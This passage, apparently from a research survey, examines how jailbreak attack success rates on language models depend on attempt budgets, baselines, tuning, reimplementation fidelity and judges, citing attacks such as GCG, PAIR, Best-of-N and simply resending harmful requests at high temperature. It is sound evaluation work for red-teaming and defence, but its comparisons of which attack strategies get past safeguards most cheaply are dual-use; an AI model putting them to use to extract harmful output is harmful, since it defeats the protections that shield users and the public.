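An attack that gets more tries has more chances to succeed, so a gap between two success rates may come from the budgets instead of the attacks. The effect is easy to calculate if every response on a goal has the same probability $p$ of success, whatever happened before. One try then fails with probability $1-p$, and $K$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

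$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at least one of 90 tries will succeed about 60% of the time. With 392 tries, that rises to about 98%, although the responses do not improve from the first try to the last.

### When the formula fails

The formula describes one goal, but a test set contains easy and hard ones. The ASR is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^K$ over goals with different probabilities $p_i$, and rises more slowly than the formula predicts from the average probability. Suppose half the goals have $p = 0.02$ and the target never answers the other half. The average probability is still 0.01, but the ASR after 90 tries is 42% instead of 60%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many tries are allowed.

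Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in published data from repeated attacks on several well-known models with 159 HarmBench requests. On each request, the chance of never succeeding fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, the shortfall (strictly, the negative logarithm of the success rate) usually fell only as a power of $K$. Under the exponential rule, doubling the tries squares the chance of failure, so 0.1 becomes 0.01. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.4, doubling the tries only lowers 0.1 to about 0.076. The researchers prove that a power law appears when enough requests have success probabilities close to zero. Attacks succeed early on the easy requests, and the remaining tries go to requests on which hardly any try works. Llama 3 8B was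 an exception, because the attack eventually succeeded on every request and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use unequal difficulty to predict what a larger budget would achieve. They assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For large budgets, the success rate after $N$ tries then follows approximately from the rate after a smaller number $n$:

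$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A small $\alpha$ means many goals are very hard. If the ASR is 70% after 100 tries and $\alpha = 0.4$, the formula predicts 88% after 1,000 tries. If all goals were equally hard, the ASR would be almost 100%. With 100 tries per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. But a Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the prediction will eventually be too high if the target never answers certain goals.

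Attacks with different values of $\alpha$ can swap ranks as the budget grows. Feng and colleagues found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the text did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, with one try but better with 15.

The formula also fails for adaptive attacks, because they use earlier responses to write the next prompt. If $p_k$ is the probability that try $k$ succeeds after all earlier tries have failed, the chance of success within $K$ tries is $1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k)$. During the search, $p_k$ rises if the feedback is useful, but it may fall if the attack keeps refining a hopeless idea.

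Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tested whether prompts improve during a search. They ran five attacks, saved the prompt from every step and sampled many responses to each. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently found better prompts than the ones they started with. Much of the success of some attacks that look adaptive may therefore come from the extra tries. AutoDAN, however, had little room for improvement on two of the four models because its handwritten starting templates already worked well.

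Tries can also depend on each other because they share a prompt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) analyzes an attack that sends random variants of a request, and proves that several responses to one variant are never more likely to succeed than one response to each of the same number of fresh variants. Suppose half of all variants have a 20% chance of success per response and the rest have none. Ten fresh variants succeed 65% of the time, but ten responses to one random variant succeed only 45% of the time. However, a fresh variant can take more computation than another response to the same variant, since the model has to process a new prompt before it responds. If processing the prompt takes as much computation as generating one response, the most efficient mix in the paper's fitted model is about four responses per variant.

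### Best of 392 against one

Generation Exploitation, an attack from 2023, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings, such as temperature. Its inventors reported an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

In Chouldechova and colleagues' reconstruction of the two procedures, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a classifier then judged it. GCG optimized its text for 500 steps and got one response at the end. If each response had a 1% chance of succeeding, the goal would almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation and almost never for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a better comparison would give GCG credit if any of 392 texts from its 500 steps worked.

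If the budget is computation, however, GCG had much more of it. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step takes as much computation as sampling about 92 responses. At that rate, 500 steps take as much computation as 46,000 responses, more than 100 times what Generation Exploitation used. This conversion is rough because the models and settings differed, but it suggests that GCG could have sampled 392 responses from its final prompt for less than 1% more computation. We can't tell from the published numbers how well it would then have done.

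Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much the sampling settings contribute. They used the same 100 goals on two sizes of Llama 2 and drew 49 responses per goal under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

The best-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays the same. Suppose that at a low temperature, an attack succeeds every time on 20 of 100 goals and never on the other 80. Both rates are then 20%. At a higher temperature, the attack might succeed 60% of the time on the 20 easy goals and 10% of the time on the other 80. The one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is above 99%.

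Chouldechova and colleagues saw this kind of change in their data. At higher temperatures, many goals became less likely to succeed on a single try, but fewer had a success probability near zero. The probabilities spread out over more values, which the researchers measure as higher entropy. Higher entropy does not mean higher variance. In the example, the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.04 because the goals are no longer all at the extremes. The best-of-49 rate rises because fewer goals are near zero.

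So the settings mostly didn't make a single response more likely to succeed. They helped when the attack could draw many responses and count only the best one. This is still useful to an attacker who can make 49 tries, but it isn't evidence that Generation Exploitation beats GCG. The attack amounts to repeating an unmodified request, so its high score also shows how strong that simple baseline can be.

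### A ranking that reversed

More recent comparisons also mix very different budgets. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 AdvBench goals. Each attack kept its own configuration:

| Attack | Target responses per goal | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | A translation program |
| DeepInception | 1 | A handwritten template |
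| In-context attack | 1 | Twenty example exchanges in the prompt |
| Persuasive prompts | 5 | A helper model that paraphrases |
| GCG | 1 | 250 optimization steps with 512 candidates each |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 100 optimization steps with 256 candidates each |
| Rewriting | Up to 25 | Extra calls to the target, to rewrite prompts and check for refusals |
| PAIR | Up to 9 | One helper model that rewrites and another that judges |

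Nguyen and colleagues then changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna. In the original runs, rewriting had succeeded on 64% of the goals and DeepInception on 32%. They gave DeepInception five responses per goal instead of one, and gave rewriting one search stream of up to five rounds instead of five such streams. This reversed the ranking, with DeepInception rising to 66% and rewriting falling to 16%.

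DeepInception's gain is about what you would expect from extra tries. If every goal had a 32% chance of success per response, five responses would succeed at least once on about 85% of goals. The observed rate is 66%, and a lower rate is expected if some goals are much harder than others.

The drop for rewriting is harder to interpret, because the attack lost starting points as well as responses. Each stream begins from its own prompt and builds on its earlier attempts, so a single stream explores fewer ideas. Nguyen and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. By a rough calculation, the number of streams could explain most of the drop. If one stream has a 16% chance of succeeding on any given goal, the chance that at least one of five independent streams succeeds is 58%, fairly close to the original 64%. Running five streams for one round each would test this, because it would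 keep the five starting points but use only five responses.

Even the new budgets equalized only the number of candidate answers. He et al. would also count the rewriting attack's extra calls to the target. If each round needs one rewrite, one answer and one check, five rounds take 15 calls, three times as many as DeepInception used.

### What a try costs

Target responses are a natural unit for budgeting attacks on commercial services. He et al. point out that providers limit how fast a customer can send requests, watch for abuse and may suspend accounts. An attack that needs 10,000 responses may take little computation and still fail because the provider closes the account. Attackers who run an open model on their own computer don't face this risk, so computation is the more important limit for them.

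An attack can make fewer target calls by making more helper-model calls. In the comparison by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.7% of goals on average across five targets and needed 3.9 target calls per goal. It needs few target calls because a helper model rewrites each prompt, sometimes several times, before it goes to the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR and Rainbow Teaming needed more target calls than ReNeLLM but far fewer helper calls. No attack that used a helper model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success level the researchers checked. Someone who pays for each target response and runs a small helper model for free might choose ReNeLLM, while someone with an open target might choose PAIR.

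Counting calls also doesn't measure their length. The in-context attack in the table uses only one target response, but its prompt contains twenty example exchanges. Many providers charge for input text as well as output. For their 30 rebuilt attacks, Fang and colleagues plotted success against the average number of tokens (the word pieces that models process) per query. PAIR and GTA had high success rates but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM and two other attacks with competitive rates.

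Researchers most often leave out human work when they count what an attack requires. CodeAttack uses eight handwritten templates and no search. In the tests by He and colleagues, it succeeded on 90.7% of goals on average with at most eight target calls. Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered copies of the request, reached only 81.3% with up to 100 calls. He and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count the work of writing the templates. An expert might need days to write them, but only once, so the time per goal is high for 50 goals and negligible for 50,000. The same is true of the computation needed to optimize a text that works on many goals or models. To compare attacks fairly, researchers therefore have to list one-time work and computation separately from what each additional goal requires.

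### Comparing attacks at equal computation

Counting computation puts very different attacks on one scale. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the arithmetic operations that three attacks need, assuming that passing $L$ tokens through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ operations. JailBroken picks one of eight templates at random, so each step needs only a response from the target and a verdict from the judge. PAIR adds a call to a helper model. GCG instead adds the scoring of 128 candidate texts and a gradient calculation, which the researchers count as three more passes through the target.

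In the experiments, the target typically writes 250 tokens, the judge reads 2,000 and the text that GCG optimizes has 100. If the target and the judge are the same size, a JailBroken step processes 2,250 tokens, while a GCG step processes $131 \times 100 + 2{,}250 = 15{,}350$, almost seven times as many. The measured gap was similar. On the base version of an open model called Tulu 3, all three attacks had an ASR of 100% after ten steps, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to reach 50%.

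In this example, the judge uses most of the compute in a JailBroken step. Without the judge, a GCG step would take about 53 times as much compute as a JailBroken step, instead of seven times. For an attacker who can recognize a useful answer without a judge model, the ratio between the two attacks is therefore much higher than the published one.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that computation converts into money or running time by a fixed factor, so attacks rank the same on all three measures. This is reasonable if everything runs on the same hardware, as in their experiments. There, a GCG run took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, and a run of either of the other two attacks took about an hour or less. The argument is doubtful for an attack that combines a local helper with a commercial target, because the same amount of computation is free on the helper but costs money on the target.

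Comparing targets by computation is also tricky. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. That difference accounts for most of the apparent gain in robustness. Beyer and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing computation by the number of parameters.

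Beyer and colleagues also treat sampling as part of the attack. With a fixed amount of computation, an attacker can improve the prompt or draw more responses from the prompts already found. One improvement step takes as much computation as drawing about 35 responses in PAIR and 392 in a variant of GCG. Many published attacks take many steps and then draw a single response. When Beyer and colleagues moved computation from improving prompts to sampling, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation. In some cases the attack matched its old success rate with about a hundredth of the computation.

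Part of this gain comes from moving to a best-of-K rule, which also gives the judge more chances to wrongly count a failed attempt as a success. The rule suits an attacker who needs one harmful response and can recognize it, but is much less suitable for someone who wants a prompt that works reliably, which was the goal of some of the original attacks.

The number of responses per goal also affected which model looked safer. After 250 steps of GCG, one response per goal gave an ASR of 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per goal, the ASR was 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama. Gemma was less likely to comply on any one try, but it complied at least once on more of the goals.

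Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) compared four kinds of attack on a shared computation scale in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. They found that prompt-rewriting attacks used computation more efficiently than optimization-based ones. Success rose quickly as computation increased, then leveled off. The efficiency result agrees with Ehghaghi and colleagues, who found GCG the least efficient of their three attacks in nearly every test.

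### Success plotted against budget

Optimization researchers face the same problem, because one algorithm may be best after 100 evaluations and another after 100,000. Each run gives a curve of the best value found so far against the number of evaluations. A fixed-budget measure cuts the curves vertically, comparing the values that algorithms reach after, say, 1,000 evaluations. A fixed-target measure, like COCO's, cuts them horizontally, counting the evaluations each algorithm needs to reach a given value.

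Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because the results are easier to interpret. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) gives the example that "ten times faster" means more to most people than a solution that is 0.2% better. The drawback is that some runs never reach the target. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) handles these runs with the expected running time. If $s$ of $r$ runs succeed after $T$ evaluations on average, and failed runs stop at $B$, this is

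$$\frac{r-s}{s}\,B + T.$$

For example, if four of ten runs succeed after an average of 300 evaluations and the other six stop at 1,000, the expected running time is 1,800 evaluations.

A third approach, called anytime performance, uses the whole curve. Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, measure it by the area over the convergence curve (AOCC). Let $y_b$ be the base-10 logarithm of the gap between the best value found in the first $b$ evaluations and the true minimum. With lower and upper limits $l = -8$ and $u = 2$,

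$$\mathrm{AOCC} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(1-\frac{\min(\max(y_b,\,l),\,u)-l}{u-l}\right).$$

A gap of 100 or more scores 0, and a gap of $10^{-8}$ or less scores 1. The AOCC is the average score over the run. If the gaps after four evaluations are 100, 0.001, 0.001 and $10^{-8}$, the scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the AOCC is 0.5. An algorithm that finds good solutions early scores higher than one that reaches the same value only at the end.

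Vermetten and colleagues also compared algorithms at seven fixed budgets, from 10 to 10,000 evaluations per dimension, and the best algorithm often changed with the budget. On two of the functions, a version of differential evolution did well at low budgets, but a variant of CMA-ES overtook it as the budget grew.

The counterpart for jailbreak attacks is a curve of ASR against the number of target responses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this curve, and He and colleagues plot it for 11 attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had an ASR of 60.5% after five target calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, TAP was at 91.5% and Best-of-N at 96.0%. That final gap is only nine of 200 goals, so there is stronger evidence that TAP lost its lead than that Best-of-N overtook it.

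The two kinds of curve are closely related. According to *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (2024), the AOCC is equivalent to setting infinitely many target values between the two limits and measuring how many of them a run has reached at each point. A jailbreak attack has only one target value per goal, namely success, so the corresponding measure is the average height of the ASR curve. It follows directly from two numbers that He and colleagues report. If $\bar c$ is the average number of target calls per goal, counting $B$ for each failed goal, then

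$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathrm{ASR}(b) = 1-\frac{\bar c-\mathrm{ASR}(B)}{B}.$$

This holds because a goal that first succeeds on call $c$ counts as a success at $B-c+1$ of the $B$ budgets, and a failed goal counts at none. TAP used 16.2 calls on average and Best-of-N used 27.4, so their average heights are 0.85 and 0.74. TAP scores higher on this measure even though Best-of-N has a higher success rate at the full budget.

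The average height depends on where the curve ends. If Best-of-N kept its lead up to 1,000 calls, it would be ahead for most of the curve and could have the higher average too. A single number also can't show where two curves cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted PAIR's success against the computation it used, both on Qwen3 4B and on a version with extra safety training. The original model was more robust when the attacker used little computation, but the safety-trained version was more robust when the attacker used more.

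Reading the success rate at every budget off one long run can be unfair to attacks that use early calls to prepare for later ones. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, learns strategies from the target's early responses to use later. Its success rate after the first five calls of a long run is a poor guide to how well it would do if configured for a budget of five.

The target's temperature also affects the shape of the curve. He and colleagues ran every target at temperature 0, where repeating a prompt should give the same response, so a fixed template gains nothing from a second try. At the temperature of 0.8 that Nguyen and colleagues used, five tries doubled DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna. Setting the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable therefore also removes the benefit that a template attack would get from extra tries at ordinary settings.

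## Baselines: what a new method has to beat

Even when every method has the same budget, a new one can win because its rivals are weak. *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research* (LaTorre, Molina and colleagues, 2020) criticizes researchers for often comparing new metaheuristics only with basic or very similar algorithms. It recommends including the best methods known for the chosen test problems and dropping classic algorithms that newer ones have clearly outperformed.

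The choice of rivals strongly affects how good a new algorithm looks. LaTorre and colleagues ranked SHADE-ILS, their own algorithm for problems with very many variables, against three others on every function of a standard test suite. Its average rank was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for the suite's reference algorithm and 3.1 for an earlier algorithm built on similar ideas. SHADE-ILS looks like a large advance over those two, but its lead over the third, a previous competition winner with an average rank of 2.1, only just reached the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.048).

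Papers also often don't compare the new method with a version that lacks its new parts. LaTorre and colleagues describe a successful competition entry that added several components to an older algorithm. A later analysis found that only one of these components improved the results significantly, and that the others pulled the search toward the origin. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their jailbreak attack. They replaced its fruit fly algorithm with random search and found that most of the attack's success remained.

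### Random search against 294 optimizers

Random search draws random points from the allowed range and keeps the best one. It never uses the scores to decide where to look next, so an optimizer that can't beat it gets no benefit from its more complicated rules on that problem.

Vermetten and colleagues included random search as a baseline in their benchmark of 294 implementations. They took 282 from four public libraries of nature-inspired and other optimizers and added 12 baselines, which also included PSO, differential evolution and CMA-ES. Each implementation ran with default settings on 24 functions in 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, with five runs on each of ten versions of every function. This came to 1,411,200 runs, each with 10,000 evaluations per dimension.

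An implementation counted as worse than random search if its AOCC, which rewards finding good solutions early, was at least 10% lower. On one function, random search beat over 30% of the implementations. In two dimensions, some implementations lost to random search on all 24 functions. Vermetten and colleagues suspect that the code for these implementations doesn't fully work, so the results may be due to faults in the libraries rather than in the published algorithms.

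Fewer implementations did worse than random search on average in higher dimensions, but random search is much weaker there. Beating it in 20 dimensions is a very low bar. If a good region covers a tenth of the range in every coordinate, a random point lands in it one time in 100 in two dimensions, but one time in $10^{20}$ in 20 dimensions. On some functions random search had an AOCC of zero, so no implementation could do worse.

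The best implementation was BIPOP-CMA-ES, an established version of CMA-ES that restarts its search with larger and smaller populations. But some of the metaphor-named algorithms beat several of the baselines. Cuckoo search did especially well, although Camacho-Villalón and colleagues had found nothing new in it. Performance and originality therefore need to be assessed separately.

The ranking also depends on what one wants from an optimizer. Only 45 implementations finished in the top three on any of the 96 combinations of function and dimension. The classical method multiBFGS did so 26 times but came only 14th on average, because it did poorly on other functions. RRA was in the top three on just one function in 20 dimensions, yet adding it to the set of baselines improved the set considerably. Vermetten and colleagues point out that comparing every new method by its average can hide methods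 like these, which do well only on certain functions.

The benchmark is strong evidence that many available implementations are poor, but weaker evidence about how the good ones rank. Nobody tuned the 294 implementations for these functions, and some default settings may suit the functions better than others. Hansen helped create both CMA-ES and this test suite, so CMA-ES may have had an advantage. Vermetten and colleagues also note that even random search could look good if it were compared only with the implementations it beat.

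### Asking the same question again

For jailbreak attacks, the counterpart of random search is to resend the harmful request unchanged until a response counts as a successful jailbreak. If the target samples its responses at random, each try can produce a different response. Any attack that gets several tries should beat this baseline with the same number of tries, but published comparisons often try the unmodified request only once.

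Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, each with about 50 tries per goal, against a baseline with a single response to each unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline success rate was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and the success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had a reported rate of 0.88 ± 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6.

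There are several reasons not to treat 0.83 and 0.88 as a near tie. Chouldechova and colleagues could not use exactly the same judge, though they expected the two judges to agree on most responses. Many of the 160 requests are harmless, which raises both rates and leaves less room for a good attack to show an advantage. A temperature of 2.0 also makes responses much more random, and some of the attacks might have benefited from it too. Still, the result shows that a one-response baseline was far too weak for attacks with 50 tries.

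Nguyen and colleagues used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in the program that ran the model. They sent each of 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three judges was used, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. With one response per request, the rate was 0% with all three judges.

Under the judge that gave 50%, repeated asking had a higher success rate than all eight attacks in their main experiment, none of which succeeded on more than 30% of the goals on this model. But repeated asking had 100 responses per goal, while the attacks had between one and 25. If all the goals were equally hard, a rate of 50% after 100 responses would mean only 16% after 25. The actual rate after 25 could be higher, since the goals probably differ in difficulty, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report it.

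The attacks compare better when each method gets only one response per goal. DeepInception, a fixed template, succeeded on 15 of the 50 goals, while the unmodified requests succeeded on none, so the template clearly made each response more likely to succeed. Repeating the unmodified request is a strong baseline for this model when it is easy to get many responses, but the attacks still have some value.

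Some attacks did worse than no attack. On Vicuna 7B, the same judge rated 24% of the unmodified requests as successful after one response, but only 6% of the translated requests, even though the translation attack had four tries per goal. This is like an optimizer doing worse than random search. Without the baseline, the 6% would have looked like a modest success.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting two baselines: the unmodified request with one response, and the unmodified request with as many responses as the attack gets. The first helps show how the target normally behaves, and the second separates the effect of the attack from that of extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as an even stronger baseline. It also changes the request at random, which can produce wordings that the target happens to respond to differently.

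### Does repeated asking work on newer models?

Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models withstand repeated requests. The most useful newer evidence is from *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026), which tested three models, including Gemma 4 31B, on 100 harmful goals.

They estimated the chance that a single response is harmful. For each prompt, they took the 100 most likely first tokens, made the model start with each one in turn, and sampled 100 continuations. They then weighted the results by how often the model would choose each token. On Gemma 4 31B, about 3.5% of responses to unmodified requests were harmful, according to their judge. The best of nine existing attacks raised this to 63%, about 18 times as much.

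With a 3.5% success rate on a single try, asking 50 times could succeed on anywhere from about 3.5% to about 83% of the goals. The rate would stay near 3.5% if the model always answered the same three or four goals and never answered the rest. It would reach about 83% if all the goals were equally hard.

Zhou and Wang have some evidence that the weakness isn't confined to a few goals. They looked at the unmodified requests for which Gemma 4's most likely first token never led to a harmful response. For 68% of these requests, at least one of the other 99 tokens led to harmful responses at least half the time. Repeated asking might therefore eventually succeed on many goals. But such a token may come up only once in a million responses, so researchers still need an experiment that counts the tries.

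The target's defenses can also weaken the baseline. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a new defense against Best-of-N with up to 7,200 randomly altered requests per goal. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline again for each target, because a high Best-of-N score on one version of a model doesn't carry over to a better-defended version.

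There is also some evidence from GPT-5.1, though not for unmodified requests. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on this model, those that draw independent variants of a prompt had a mean success rate of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for those that use the target's responses to steer the search. On GPT-4 the order was reversed, at 45.0% and 71.5%. Most of the difference on GPT-5.1 comes from one idea for wording prompts rather than from how the attacks search. Two of the five attacks in the first group are variants from the same paper, with rates of 90% and 94%, and the other three average only about 24%. The results therefore don't show that feedback no longer helps on newer models.

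### The best old attack for each goal

Attackers can use a different method for each goal, so a new attack should also add something to the existing ones taken together. For Gemma 4, Zhou and Wang used one set of responses to choose the strongest of nine existing attacks for each goal, then measured its success on a fresh set. The average chance of a harmful response was 88%, compared with 63% for the best single attack.

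The paper also presents a new attack, which reached 79%. In the main comparison it leads the best existing attack by 16 points, but it falls short of the 88% reached by choosing among the nine existing attacks. Choosing takes many extra responses to those attacks, and the new attack's search also needs extra responses, so a fair comparison would have to count both. Still, someone who already has the nine attacks might gain less from adding the new one than that lead suggests.

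The new attack could still be valuable if it succeeds on goals where all nine others fail, much as RRA improved the set of baseline optimizers by doing well on one function. Readers could check this from a list of the goals on which each attack succeeded, but not from average success rates.

### Equal tuning

A strong baseline can lose because nobody tuned it for the benchmark. Most methods have settings, such as the population size in an evolution strategy or the number of search streams in a rewriting attack. LaTorre and colleagues warn that a new method gets an unfair advantage if its authors tune it for the chosen benchmark but run the baselines with settings that other people chose for other problems. Ideally researchers would tune every method, but this can take more computation than they have.

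Leaving every method at its default settings, as Vermetten and colleagues did, takes less work than tuning them and at least applies the same rule to all of them. It's a reasonable test of what a user gets straight from a library. It doesn't make the amount of tuning equal, though, because some inventors chose their defaults after long experiments and others may have guessed.

Tuning can also produce a lead by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a new attack on 50 goals, and every setting has a true success rate of 50%. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. A rival with the same true rate that runs only once will score about 50%, so the new attack will appear to win by about 13 points although it is no better.

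The solution is to choose settings on one set of goals and report results on another. Xu and colleagues measured how much this matters for their optimizers written by a language model. Each run produced 200 candidate programs and kept the one with the best training score. On new versions of the same functions, the chosen programs scored about 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was small there, but many published leads are also small.

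Researchers should merge near-duplicate goals before setting some aside to test a jailbreak attack. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so a random split would put versions of the same request in both halves, and tuning an attack on one half would practically be tuning it on the other. Zhou and Wang used fresh responses to the same goals, which removes the luck of individual draws but, as they acknowledge, can't show whether the choice of attack would work for new requests.

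Held-out targets matter too, because an attack may depend on a peculiarity of one model. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, one attack succeeded on every goal with Qwen3 14B and on none with GPT-OSS-120B. If its inventors had tuned and tested it only on Qwen3 14B, they would have had a perfect score and no sign of the problem. A paper that makes a claim about only one model doesn't need a second target, but most papers that present a new attack claim more than that.

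"Equal effort" can mean the same number of configurations tried, the same number of target responses or the same computation. Configurations are the easiest to count, but counting them favors simple methods, since 20 trials cover most of the possibilities for a method with one parameter and very few for a method with ten. Giving each method the same number of responses on the same tuning goals seems fairer, because its users can then decide how to use them. An inventor's months of informal changes also count as tuning, but hardly anyone records them, so a final test on goals and targets not used in development is more trustworthy than any attempt to reconstruct the effort.

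Sampling settings are almost the only thing to tune in repeated asking, but they can matter a lot when only one of many responses has to succeed. If the attacker may choose the temperature, evaluators should tune it for both the baseline and the new attack. If the target is a commercial service with a fixed temperature, both should use that temperature.

The March 2026 study *Claudini* followed better practice by comparing its new attacks with tuned versions of older ones and using held-out tests.

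### Rebuilding a rival correctly

A comparison also depends on whether the baseline works like the published method. Xu and colleagues ran the grey wolf optimizer from two public libraries on the five-dimensional shifted sphere function. In a test run, one version reached an error of 0.001 and the other 6,500.

For comparison with the second figure, random search with 10,000 evaluations, the budget in the study's main runs, would typically reach an error of about 450 on this function. A new optimizer that reached an error of 100 would easily beat one library's grey wolf optimizer and lose badly to the other's. If a paper says only that it used "the grey wolf optimizer", readers don't have enough information to interpret the result.

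The gap can also depend on the evaluation budget. Vermetten and colleagues compared two versions of L-SHADE, a form of differential evolution with a fairly detailed published description. One did better with few evaluations, while the other did much better with large budgets in higher dimensions.

The largest check of this kind for jailbreak attacks is the project by Fang and colleagues. Before running their 30 rebuilt attacks with a common test set and judge, they tried to reproduce one published result for each. They matched the original target, settings and test set, and used the original judge where they could. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published results.

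The individual gaps behind that average ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and their average size, ignoring the sign, was 5.7 points. If two rebuilt attacks each miss by about that much in random directions, the difference between them will be off by about 8 points on average. A 5-point lead over a rebuilt attack is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

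Mistakes in the code explain at most part of the 5.7 points. If an original team and a rebuilding team each tested an attack on 50 independently chosen goals, and its true success rate was 80%, their results would differ by about 6 points on average through chance alone. The judges also differed in some cases, such as when the original papers used people and Fang and colleagues used a model. The gaps therefore look fairly small for experiments of this size, but they still limit how finely one can rank attacks.

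The average gap of 0.26 points also slightly overstates how well the rebuilt attacks match the published rates. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, Fang and colleagues had an AI agent look for the cause and repair the code. They did not do the same for attacks that scored too high. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the repairs reduced the mean shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the average gap over all 30 attacks would have been almost two points lower.

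Repairing only the weak versions makes sense for a baseline, because one that is too weak creates false wins. But a rebuilt attack can also differ from the original. The rebuilt attack that exceeded its published rate by 20 points did so partly because it retried failed steps more reliably. It is a stronger baseline, but comparing a new method with it doesn't show how the published attack would have done.

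Using the original code makes a large difference to a rebuilt attack's success rate. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both with and without it. The versions built with the code averaged 86.3% and those built without it averaged 66.5%, while the published rates averaged 77.0%. A new attack with a 75% success rate would have beaten only the average of the versions built without the code. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable public code, so anyone comparing against them has to work from the paper.

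The attack that remained 16 points below its published rate after the repair attempt seemed to have the right logic. The gap probably came partly from the message format, the maximum response length and the behavior of the company's service. Few papers describe these details in full.

Researchers can catch such problems by reproducing a rival method's published result before they change its settings. If their result is close to the published one, they can move the method to the common goals, budget and judge with some confidence. If it falls far short, they should look for the reason before they report that their own method did better. The comparison in which TAP did so badly against the fruit fly attack needed a check like this.

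## Judges: who decides that an attack worked

Two teams can run the same attack on the same goals with the same budget and still publish very different success rates if they use different judges. One judge may check only that the target didn't refuse, while another checks that the response would help someone who wanted to do harm, and many responses pass only the first check.

### What each kind of judge detects

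The simplest judge is keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals such as "I cannot help with that". In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), the prompt requested an advertisement for a dangerous product and the target responded with a safety warning. The keyword judge counted this as a success because the warning didn't begin with a listed phrase. Keyword matching can also count a successful attack as a failure when the target apologizes and then complies.

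Some judges are classifiers trained on labeled examples. HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B, takes a description of a harmful behavior and a response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behavior. Some early studies instead used moderation classifiers, which detect toxic content regardless of the request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* points out that a response can be toxic without answering the request, and that a dangerous answer can use neutral language.

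A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if given written instructions. Some instructions require only a yes or no, while others split the decision into parts. JADES, for example, divides the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) first checks for a refusal and decodes the response if necessary. It then scores how far the response legitimizes harm and how far it enables harm, and finally applies a rule for that type of hazard.

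The best-known scoring guide comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge model decides whether the target refused ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the response is. The score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

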